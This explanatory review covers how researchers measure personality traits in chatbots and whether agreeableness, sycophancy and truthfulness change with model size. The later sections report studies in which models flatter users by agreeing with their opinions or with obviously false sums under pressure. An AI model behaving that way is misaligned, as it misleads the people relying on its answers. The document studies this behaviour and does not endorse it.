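Personality can't be observed directly, so psychologists have to check that a test measures what it is supposed to, as St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* explains. Researchers from Cambridge and Google DeepMind, including Gregory Serapio-García, did this for 18 models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) calls the result the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots. According to the Russian news site Rambler's *У чат-ботов обнаружили разные черты «личностей»*, the team gave each model a long and a short Big Five questionnaire and checked whether the scores agreed with each other and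 with the model's performance on other tasks. The researchers could also change the scores with specially written prompts, and the changes carried over to social media posts the models wrote.

Serapio-García doesn't think a questionnaire is enough by itself. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, he warns that a chatbot can give answers that indicate it is very agreeable, yet behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

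Another type of test presents the model with situations. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues introduce TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They used a large collection of everyday knowledge to expand the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. A situational question might describe a colleague who has missed a third deadline and offer several reactions, some kind and some harsh. The score could be the share of situations in which the model picks a kind reaction.

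A test with this many questions can detect much smaller differences than one with a few dozen statements. If TRAIT's questions are spread evenly over its eight traits, each trait has 1,000, so the standard error of a percentage score is at most 1.6 points. But the model still only picks from a list of reactions, and it may write something different to the colleague.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

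In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models behave as their questionnaire scores suggest. They first gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and working towards goals) to six small base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They varied the prompt and the randomness of the output, which gave 27 answers to each question.

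Han and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness, by about 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations, and lower on neuroticism, by about 1. Their regression uses the scores to predict whether a model is instruction-tuned, not the reverse, so the direction of the differences is more certain than their size. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

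The tuned models also answered more consistently. Their Big Five scores varied 40% less, except for agreeableness, where the difference was not significant. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with the four desirable traits and fell with neuroticism, much as it does in people. In the base models, it was reliably related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness.

To test whether the scores predict behaviour, the researchers used twelve instruction-tuned models: the six small ones and six large ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They adapted tasks that psychologists use with people:

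- a card game, in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some bring gains and others losses
- a word task, which measures how strongly the model associates social groups with good or bad words
- factual questions, which test whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same when it reviews its answer
- moral dilemmas, which the model answers alone and then again after a user has expressed the opposite opinion

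Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 5% of the links would pass the usual significance cutoff by chance, so the scores do seem to contain some information about behaviour. However, a researcher can't infer what a score implies for a model from what it implies for a person.

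Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat better. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the expected direction in 43–50% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Only the last result was clearly better than chance. One model out of twelve is too little evidence for a threshold, particularly since the models differ in training as well as size.

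Han and colleagues then prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. In one of their analyses, an increase of one standard deviation in it multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy on the moral dilemmas multiplied those odds by 1.03, which is practically no effect. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not the risks the models took in the card game.

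This seems to conflict with the finding of Serapio-García and his co-authors that such changes carry over to other tasks. The difference may be that a social media post can show warmth in its wording, as a questionnaire answer can, while a decision on a moral dilemma or in a card game needn't involve tone. The results of Han and colleagues are good evidence against using questionnaires to predict decisions, but they don't show whether a high agreeableness score goes with a warmer tone, because none of their tasks measured tone.

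### The language of the test

If a questionnaire measures something stable, translating it shouldn't change the score much. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* describes a study in *Royal Society Open Science* that tested this. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the 60-statement BFI-2, a newer version of the inventory, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. Each model answered it 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, and Le Chat also answered in French.

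The models' scores varied by language. GPT-4o's average openness score was 4.74 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3's was 4.83 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin. Gemini scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism in Mandarin than in English. No model's scores fully matched those of the people surveyed in the corresponding country.

The openness shifts are tiny. The BFI-2 has twelve statements per trait, so a difference of 0.07 in the average score is less than one point on a single statement. Differences this small can still be detected because chatbots give nearly the same answers every time. Both models also scored close to the maximum of 5, which leaves little room for a difference. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of language from that of training data, model design or the way the models interpreted the translated statements.

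An earlier study found variation that is harder to attribute to translation. *A study has shown that ChatGPT displays different "personalities"*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), reports that GPT-4o's answers to a different questionnaire varied significantly across six languages. The researchers also asked the model to answer as a native English speaker from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or Ireland, and the resulting profiles matched national stereotypes. Those answers show that the model can imitate a national character on request, but they don't show which traits it has without such a request.

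A researcher who compares models of different sizes should give them all the same questionnaire in the same language, because otherwise a difference of a few hundredths of a point could come from the wording.

### Rating the replies

Judges can also rate traits from text. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes a study in which 70 people and seven chatbots filled in questionnaires and wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writers' personalities from the texts. Both human and AI judges could assess openness and conscientiousness fairly easily from a few paragraphs by a chatbot, but they did badly on narcissism. This is some evidence that questionnaire scores and writing are related, although a self-description is also a kind of self-report.

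A judge can score each reply separately. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a strong model to score the replies of 18 models against detailed rubrics for traits including sycophancy. Keeping the scale consistent is hard, because a judge must decide what counts as a 4 for friendliness and apply that standard to thousands of unrelated conversations.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) avoids this by comparing two replies to the same prompt. A judge model picks the reply that shows more of a trait, or marks the trait as not applicable. The list has 40 traits in five groups: format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. The paper defines a personality trait as anything that distinguishes one model's replies from another's and isn't usually considered an ability. That includes the use of bold text and emojis, which the Big Five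 don't cover. Some traits on the list, such as being more factually correct, are hard to separate from ability.

Their score, called strength, combines how often the judge picks the model's reply with how often the trait applies. Because the judge sees the two replies in random order, the formula reduces to

strength = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

Suppose a judge compares 500 pairs of replies and finds the tested model friendlier in 150, the other model friendlier in 50, and no difference in 300. The strength of friendliness is then (150 − 50)/500, or 0.2. A score of 1 would mean the judge found the tested model friendlier in every pair, and a score of −1 would mean the judge found the other model friendlier in every pair.

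Findeis and colleagues used 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. They compared ten models with GPT-4o, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. To measure how much each company's chatbot changed between versions, they took the largest difference between any two versions on each trait and averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The result was 0.26 for three versions of ChatGPT, and 0.13 for both three versions of Gemini and four versions of Claude. ChatGPT varied more even though its versions were released closer together.

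Much of ChatGPT's figure comes from length and layout. Between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, the score for bold and italic text fell from 0.69 to −0.50 and the score for long replies from 0.23 to −0.85. These two traits, together with structured formatting and conciseness, account for about two fifths of the total. The list also counts some changes twice, since longer replies are usually less concise.

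The ranking is different for friendliness alone, and it also depends on the judge. Findeis and colleagues repeated the ratings with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave these scores for a friendlier tone than GPT-4o's:

| Model | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.35 |
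| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | 0.29 |

When Gemini scored the models, Google's varied most in friendliness, with a range of nearly 0.6, compared with 0.44 for ChatGPT. When Claude scored them, ChatGPT varied most, with a range of 0.61, and Google's models varied least, with 0.30. In both sets of scores, friendliness fell and then recovered across versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

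The judges disagreed more on some traits. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for politeness with the Gemini judge and −0.22 with the Claude judge. Findeis and colleagues found signs that each judge gave its own company's models higher scores, but the effect was small, averaging about 0.02. They can't tell whether this is favouritism or a different understanding of the trait. The two judges ranked the ten models similarly on most traits, and when both found a significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction about 95% of the time. Findeis and colleagues recommend using a judge from another model family to confirm any difference between companies' models on a single trait.

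Two of the researchers also rated 101 pairs of replies on ten traits. When they and the Gemini judge both marked a trait as applicable, they chose the same reply 88% of the time on average, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. Deciding whether a trait applied at all was harder. For politeness, the two researchers agreed on this hardly more often than chance would predict. Friendliness wasn't among the ten traits, so this small check doesn't cover its scores.

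The method works well for large differences, such as those between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the model in April 2025, an experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. On the same prompts, the experimental version scored 0.92 for friendliness against the released one, meaning the judge rated its reply friendlier in at least 92% of cases. It was also much more long-winded and enthusiastic.

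Users' votes for the better reply can't replace ratings of a specific trait. In a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the strength of the link between votes and a friendlier tone was only 0.02, compared with 0.16 for longer replies. A model that rises in a ranking based on such votes may only have started writing longer replies.

### How scoring can create a threshold in a trait

Suppose that a questionnaire includes the statement "I am considerate" and that a model only ever answers "agree", which scores 4, or "disagree", which scores 2. In a slightly larger model, the probability of "agree" is 0.51 instead of 0.49. If the researcher records the most likely answer, the score jumps from 2 to 4. If the researcher calculates the expected score, it goes from

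0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.98

to 3.02. The tendency has barely changed, but one way of scoring turns it from disagreement into agreement. Researchers can run into this without intending to, because a common setting makes a model always output its most likely answer.

Averaging over many items smooths out the jump, as it does on a multiple-choice test, unless many answers change at the same model size. Several may well change together, because statements about the same trait are similar.

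A strict definition of friendliness can have a similar effect. Suppose a researcher counts a chat as friendly only if all ten of the model's replies are friendly. If each reply is independently friendly with the same probability, the share of friendly chats is that probability to the tenth power, as with the exact-match score for a ten-token answer.

| Share of friendly replies | Share of friendly chats |
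|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a chat counts as friendly only when every reply in it is friendly, a model whose replies are friendly 80% of the time would rarely appear to have friendly chats. The effect is weaker in real chats because a model tends to keep the tone it has used so far.

Comparing pairs of replies produces a less obvious distortion, because a win counts the same whether the winning reply is slightly or much warmer. For example, five models of increasing size might give replies with an average warmth of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. If each model's replies follow a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of half a point, and the judge always identifies the warmer of two replies, the strength scores depend on which model is chosen for comparison.

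| Average warmth | Compared with a model that averages 4 | Compared with a model that averages 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Warmth rises by the same amount at each step. But when the models are compared with the warmer model, the three smallest look equally cold and the rise comes at the end, much like the curve of an emergent ability. The curve is always steepest near the warmth of the comparison model. A researcher can repeat the comparison with a colder model, and if the apparent threshold moves, it was created by the method.

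### When a model can't take the test

A questionnaire tests reading as well as personality, so a small model that answers at random can seem to have a moderate personality. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that whenever a model understands a question, its answers average 4.2 for agreeableness. When it doesn't understand, it picks a number from 1 to 5 at random, which averages 3. If it understands a share q of the questions, its expected score is

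3 + 1.2 × q

The score is 3.06 at q = 0.05 and 4.08 at q = 0.9. If comprehension rose sharply at some model size, agreeableness would seem to emerge at the same size, even though the tendency behind the answers was the same in every model.

Random answers also vary more from run to run. With twelve statements, a model that guesses would typically score about 0.4 above or below 3. A model that learned to read the questionnaire would therefore become more consistent and move away from the middle of the scale. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared base models with tuned ones. Personality may therefore appear to become more stable partly because the tuned models had learned to follow instructions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the base models' scores were related to one another in some of the expected ways, which wouldn't happen if all their answers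 were random.

According to Rambler, the Cambridge study found that large models tuned to follow instructions had stable personality profiles, while small models and base models gave contradictory answers. This could mean that small models lack stable traits, or only that the questionnaire doesn't work on them.

Some wrong answers are systematic. For example, some models might agree with every statement. A model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale scores 4 for agreeableness if agreeing with each statement raises the score. If half of the statements are reversed, the same answers average out to a neutral 3, but neither score measures how the model treats users.

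Researchers can detect these problems by adding questions with known answers in the same format, such as whether the model agrees that a week has seven days. They can also include the opposite of each statement and change the order of the options. A model that fails these checks should get no personality score, rather than a score of 3. But if most small models fail, the questionnaire can't show whether they lack a trait, which is the first thing a claim of emergence requires.

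Rating replies avoids the number scale but still depends on the model's ability to write a coherent reply. A small base model may continue a user's question with more questions instead of answering it, and a judge can't sensibly rate the friendliness of the result. Researchers can instead give every model the same half-finished conversation and compare the probabilities it assigns to a warm and a cold continuation with the same content, so the model doesn't have to write a reply itself. They can also measure a trait with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Both methods give a continuous measurement, although a very small model may still be unable to tell a warm sentence from a cold one.

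## Do friendliness and other traits change with model size?

A fair test of whether size changes a trait compares models from one family that differ mainly in size. Few researchers have run such tests on personality, and most of those tests cover only two or three sizes. The most detailed is in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), the study of 18 models by researchers from Cambridge and Google DeepMind.

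### Agreeableness in three sizes of Flan-PaLM

The clearest size comparison in the study uses Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model the BFI and the longer IPIP-NEO, and asked it to answer as a person described in a short biography, such as someone who likes to remodel homes. They combined 50 biographies with five sets of instructions and five versions of the answer scale, which produced 1,250 scores per trait for each model.

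On the BFI, the median agreeableness score rose from 3.33 at 8 billion parameters to 3.67 at 62 billion and 3.89 at 540 billion. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness also rose, and neuroticism fell from 2.75 to 2.38. All of these changes are in the socially desirable direction, but they are modest. The BFI has nine statements on agreeableness, so the three medians correspond to totals of 30, 33 and 35 points out of 45.

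The IPIP-NEO scores were mostly stable. Only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably, and the median for openness stayed near 3.30 at every size. If the larger models were more agreeable in general, their agreeableness scores should have risen noticeably on the IPIP-NEO too, since it has 60 statements per trait. The rise in agreeableness on the BFI may therefore have more to do with how the models responded to that test's particular statements.

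Results from other model families are inconclusive. The desirable traits didn't rise consistently with size across the Llama 2-Chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Scores on both questionnaires rose from Mistral 7B Instruct to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o. But Mixtral also has a different architecture, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models.

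Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold. Each Flan-PaLM model is about eight times the size of the next smaller one, so a jump at 20 billion parameters would look much like one at 50 billion. If agreeableness had jumped once over a narrow range, the 62-billion-parameter model would probably have scored about the same as either the smaller or the larger model, but its score lies between theirs. A gradual rise fits these scores better, though two smaller jumps would fit them too. With only one training run at each size, chance could also account for some of the difference between scores.

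Even a clear trend in these scores wouldn't show that larger models are friendlier to users, because the models were answering as the people in the biographies. The questionnaire scores correlated well with software ratings of the models' social media posts (0.67 on average). But Serapio-García and colleagues had only the most capable model in each family write posts, so the study doesn't compare tone across model sizes.

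### Stronger, more consistent or easier to set

A trait can become stronger, so that the model scores higher on it. It can also become more consistent, so that the model gives compatible answers to different questions about it, or easier to set, so that a model asked to be disagreeable scores as disagreeable. In the instruction-tuned models, size had a clearer effect on consistency and ease of setting than on strength.

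Psychologists often measure consistency with Cronbach's α. For a questionnaire with k statements about a trait,

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the variances of the single answers / variance of the total score)

It is close to 1 when the answers rise and fall together from one prompt to the next, close to 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. If all the answers vary equally and have an average correlation of r with one another, the formula becomes

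α = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With 60 statements, even a weak correlation gives a high α, so the table works backwards from α to r for agreeableness on the IPIP-NEO. It also gives two comparisons between the questionnaires, averaged over the five traits. The first is the correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait. The second is how far that correlation exceeds the correlations between different traits, which should be lower if the questionnaires distinguish the traits.

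| Flan-PaLM | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| α for agreeableness | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average correlation r implied by α | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between questionnaires, same trait | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Lead over correlations between different traits | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Agreeableness was already consistent in the smallest model when measured by α, so it had little room to improve. Its consistency roughly tripled when measured by r, in two nearly equal steps. Neither measure suggests a jump, but size appears to matter more by r than by α.

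A cutoff can create an apparent threshold in the last row. Serapio-García and colleagues required a lead of at least 0.40 before they accepted that a questionnaire distinguishes the traits in a model. Flan-PaLM fails at 8 billion parameters and passes at 62 billion, so someone who recorded only passes and failures might conclude that a distinct personality emerges in between. Llama 2-Chat fails at all three sizes, but its lead rises from 0.15 to 0.29 to 0.39. The leads grow fairly steadily in both families, so the apparent threshold does not survive a change of metric from pass or fail to the size of the lead.

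Larger base models did not answer personality questionnaires more consistently. In Llama 2 before post-training, the correlation between the two questionnaires was about zero at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The base PaLM model with 62 billion parameters gave nearly the same BFI scores whatever the prompt, with identical 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each trait. But its answers to different statements about the same trait often contradicted one another, with α as low as −0.55. Questionnaires suit base models badly, so these results don't prove that the models lack stable habits of writing.

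The researchers tested how easily prompts could set a trait by describing it with adjectives at nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. A model that followed the prompts perfectly would move its score 4 points, from 1 to 5. Flan-PaLM 540B moved 3.67 points on average, while the smallest models struggled to move 2. Mistral 7B Instruct moved only 0.78.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B raised its agreeableness from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt mentioned only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt set all five. Size did not fully determine performance, since a 62-billion-parameter version that Google trained with a better balance between model size and amount of text did about as well as the 540-billion version at setting agreeableness alone.

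Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 2-Chat on TRAIT, where the score for a trait is the percentage of the model's chosen responses that are typical of that trait. When prompts asked for a high level of a trait, the average score over eight traits rose from 77.9 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 83.0 in the 13-billion one. When prompts asked for a low level, the average fell from 31.3 to 23.7. On average, the larger model followed the prompts better.

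Agreeableness didn't fit this pattern. The larger model was more agreeable under both prompts, scoring 92.2 to the smaller model's 83.7 when asked for high agreeableness and 43.2 to 35.0 when asked for low. The gap between the high and low scores was about 49 points for both models, so prompting didn't shift the larger model's agreeableness any more than the smaller one's. The smaller model's score for low agreeableness also varied from 31.0 to 42.5 depending on the prompt's wording, a wider range than the difference between the two models. With only two sizes, this comparison can't show whether agreeableness changes gradually or at a threshold.

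Serapio-García and colleagues point out that traits were more consistent and easier to set in the same models that did better at reading comprehension, answering questions and reasoning. They suspect that the same mechanisms are responsible. If so, larger models are better at understanding a described character and playing it. That ability might have a size threshold, but crossing it would make a model better at playing cold characters as well as warm ones.

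### Models of the same size can differ more

The unprompted scores in TRAIT show that agreeableness can vary a lot between models of similar size. Each question offers two responses typical of the trait and two that aren't, so random guessing gives a score of 50. Among base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average agreeableness was 53.2 for Llama 2, 55.7 for OLMo, 71.5 for Llama 3 and 73.8 for Mistral. Gemma, with only 2 billion parameters, scored 58.5.

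The low scores may not reflect personality, since OLMo scored fairly close to 50 on most traits, as it would if it often guessed. But the comparison still shows that replacing one point on a graph of agreeableness against size with a model from a different family would change the graph a great deal.

Post-trained models show a similar pattern. With one of the three prompt wordings, GPT-4 scored 85.1 for agreeableness and Qwen 1.5 7B-Chat scored 85.7. Although GPT-4 was far more capable than Qwen, a model doesn't need to be very large to choose agreeable responses about as often as GPT-4.

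Lee and colleagues also found correlations above 0.9 between agreeableness and scores on some ability benchmarks. This is weak evidence that friendliness grows with ability, because the comparison used few models and mixed base models with post-trained ones. Post-training can raise both agreeableness and benchmark scores, which would produce a correlation even if size had no effect on agreeableness.

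### Sycophancy grew with size in early tests

More researchers have studied how model size affects sycophancy than how it affects warmth. The first results suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. In 2022, Ethan Perez and his co-authors at Anthropic used language models to write tests of behaviour and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred (summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Their models had up to 52 billion parameters.

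Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 540 billion parameters. (The first author, Jerry Wei, is not the Wei who led the 2022 survey of emergent abilities.) They used three of the earlier tests, on politics, philosophy and research in language processing. Each prompt reveals the user's view, then asks a multiple-choice opinion question. The sycophancy score is the percentage of answers that match the user's view. When the researchers removed that view from the prompts, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched it.

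Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from PaLM 8B to PaLM 62B, and by a further 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Each step is a roughly eightfold increase in parameters, so the rise slowed as the models grew. There could be a threshold between 8 and 62 billion parameters, but with only three main sizes, the results could also fit a gradual rise that levels off. Instruction tuning had a larger effect than either increase in size, raising sycophancy in the 8B model by 26.0%.

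Wei, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason for larger models to be more sycophantic, but suggested in a footnote that they may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. A small model might be equally inclined to agree but show less sycophancy because it can't tell how a self-described liberal would answer a question about taxes. Researchers could check this by asking each model to predict the user's answer, then measuring sycophancy only on the questions where it predicts correctly.

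The trend wasn't universal even in early models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 replication in which the blogger nostalgebraist ran the test about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. Those models showed little or no sycophancy, and only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

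### Later tests gave mixed results

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports the opposite trend. It tests models against a simulated user who pressures them over several turns in three scenarios: debates, questions with a false premise, and unethical requests. The scores measure how many turns pass before the model gives way and how often it changes its position. Larger models lasted longer and changed position less often.

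A model can do well on such a test by repeating itself. In the debate scenario, base models tended to give the same output from the second turn to the fifth, which looks like firmness. The researchers therefore didn't report the usual score for these models and checked only whether they kept their position after the first objection.

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) describes a simpler test, in which the model answers a factual question and the user challenges the answer. Larger Llama 2 models were no less sycophantic than smaller ones, and larger Qwen models were more so. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the models had little room to get worse. Llama 2 13B scored 0.08% on the measure of how well a model stands by its first answer, and the best model, Qwen 7B, scored only 27.91%.

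Within each family, larger models were more accurate before the challenge, but in Qwen they also gave in to it more. The Qwen result counts against the idea that larger models resist pressure simply because they have more knowledge. Across the models, a challenge was more likely to turn a correct answer into an incorrect one than the reverse.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible reason is that some tests ask for opinions and others for facts. Yao and colleagues have a way of measuring the difference. Before any pressure, a model gives its own answer a probability p(own) and the answer that the user will suggest a probability p(suggested). Its lead is

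lead = ln(p(own) / p(suggested))

The suggestion reduces this lead by an amount called the push. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong answer 0.2 before the user suggests the wrong one. The log of their ratio is ln 3, or about 1.1. For a larger model that gives them 0.9 and 0.03, it is ln 30, or about 3.4. If the user's suggestion lowers both log ratios by 2, the small model switches to the wrong answer and the larger one doesn't. The larger model then seems less sycophantic, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. On opinion questions, a model may have little initial preference between answers, so greater knowledge does less to keep it from switching. If larger models are also better at recognising what the user wants, the suggestion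 may influence them more. Sycophancy could then rise with size on opinion questions and fall on factual ones.

But this explanation can't account for all the results. Wei, Huang and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM on 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user expressed no view, all but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree as well, including the larger ones that had rejected nearly all the sums before.

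How the user applies pressure matters too. Yao and colleagues found that models' tendency to defer to a claim in the original question behaved differently from their tendency to back down after an objection, and that the two appeared at different stages of training. When an objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. All 13 models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for larger ones. If it does hold, firmer knowledge wouldn't explain why larger models hold out longer in debates. Yao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers after a challenge, depending on the model and the wording, so a difference between two studies could easily come from the wording alone.

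Newer post-training is another possible reason, and Wei, Huang and colleagues have the best evidence that it can reverse the effect of size. They trained Flan-PaLM for another 1,000 steps on examples where a person agrees or disagrees with a claim, but the right answer depends only on whether the claim is true. Afterwards, agreement with the user on opinion questions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%, depending on the model. On the false sums, the models with 62 and 540 billion parameters answered almost perfectly even when the user was wrong, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to agree with every false sum.

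Before this training, models of every size gave in to the professor, and after it only the smallest did. Size therefore appears to help a great deal, but only when the models are tested after the training. The tests in which larger models held out longer included newer systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, while Llama 2 and the PaLM models date from 2022 and 2023. Better post-training could explain much of the difference in results, but the studies also used different tasks, so comparing them can't prove it.

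Sycophancy can also change while model size stays the same. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, switched off 20 neurons in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. On 30 questions with repeated pressure, the rate at which the model gave in fell from 36.7% to zero. However, the edit also made the model worse at correcting false claims in a single exchange. The result is preliminary because the test used so few questions.

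### A size needed to learn independence

After the extra training, Flan-PaLM's resistance to a mistaken user was absent at 8 billion parameters and nearly complete at 62 billion, which is close to a threshold in size. Wei, Huang and colleagues tried to remove every training example whose claim a model couldn't judge by itself, because such examples would teach the model to agree or disagree at random. They suggest that this didn't work for the smallest model because it may have judged many of the remaining claims correctly by luck.

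On the false sums, this candidate meets the criterion of being absent in smaller models. It is unclear how sharply it appears, because there is no model between 8 and 62 billion parameters and the only possible answers are to agree or disagree. A score based on the probability of disagreeing might reveal partial progress. The candidate also wasn't wholly unpredictable, since the smallest model already did worse on the false sums when the user expressed no view.

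The smallest model seems unable to tell whether a claim is true. A model can't learn to put truth ahead of the user's opinion if it doesn't know what is true. Any threshold here is therefore in an ability that the trait requires. It would also apply only to this training method, and a small model with better knowledge might learn to put truth first.

### A turning point in truthfulness

A much stronger claim about thresholds comes from Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, a preprint that analyses 63 base models from 16 families. It reports that in small models, better reasoning goes with lower truthfulness, while in large models the two improve together. Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For two neighbouring sizes in a family,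 he calculates

γ = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

When γ is negative, the larger model scores higher on HellaSwag but lower on TruthfulQA. The critical size is the model size at which γ changes from negative to positive.

| Family | Number of models | Critical size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 billion |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 billion |
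| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 billion |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 billion |
| Falcon | 3 | 7 billion |
| Phi | 4 | none found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none found |

Eight model sizes give a far better estimate of the turning point than three. The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each is on average about twice as large as the one before. But the estimate of 3.5 billion has a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model, so truthfulness may have kept falling throughout the family. The correlation between the two scores over all eight models is −0.989, so any recovery among the largest models was probably small. Falcon has only three models, so its turning point depends on two values of γ.

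Amin calls the change a sharp transition, but his own formula describes a gradual one:

γ = γ₀ · log₁₀(N / N_c)

Here N is the number of parameters, N_c is the critical size and γ₀ is a constant for the family. Plotted against size on a logarithmic axis, γ is a straight line. It is −0.3γ₀ at half the critical size, zero at the critical size and 0.3γ₀ at twice the critical size. The TruthfulQA score falls more and more slowly, reaches a low point and starts to rise. Any smooth U-shaped curve has such a point, so the turn doesn't require a sudden change.

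Truthfulness also doesn't fit well with the test that an emergent ability is absent in small models. Small models already have some truthfulness, and their scores decline for a while as size increases before they improve. A positive relation between two scores appears at the critical size, but that relation is not itself an ability or a trait.

The evidence on whether the change can be predicted is mixed. Pythia's loss follows a smooth power law that doesn't reveal the turning point. But Amin also fitted an equation to Pythia's benchmark scores and used it to predict the scores of Llama 2 models, with an average error of 5.6%. If such predictions hold up for other families, the change is at least partly predictable. The critical size would still be hard to guess for a new family, since it varies about sixtyfold across the families in the table.

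Amin repeated the analysis after dividing each benchmark score by the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. In five families the correlation changed from negative to positive, and in Pythia it went from −0.989 to 0.963. He takes this to mean that narrow models have trouble expressing what they represent internally. He also acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can by itself create a positive correlation, so the analysis doesn't tell us much. The original negative correlation remains when he replaces HellaSwag with tests of common sense or knowledge, but all of these comparisons use TruthfulQA.

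Amin's main independent check is also weaker than it sounds, because he used the OLMo family's scores to calibrate the boundary they are supposed to confirm, so only the other families can confirm the prediction. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, OLMo's TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1% while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. This gives a γ of zero, which Amin presents as confirmation that OLMo lies at the expected boundary.

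Even a confirmed turning point would be weak evidence about honesty as a trait. These are base models that continue text, and a larger one may learn popular misconceptions from its training data before it learns when to prefer the correct answer. To lie, the model would have to give an answer that it represents as false. Phi and Qwen3 have no falling phase at any size tested, which suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as size. Amin attributes this to their carefully selected training data, though he can't separate its effect from other differences between generations of Qwen.

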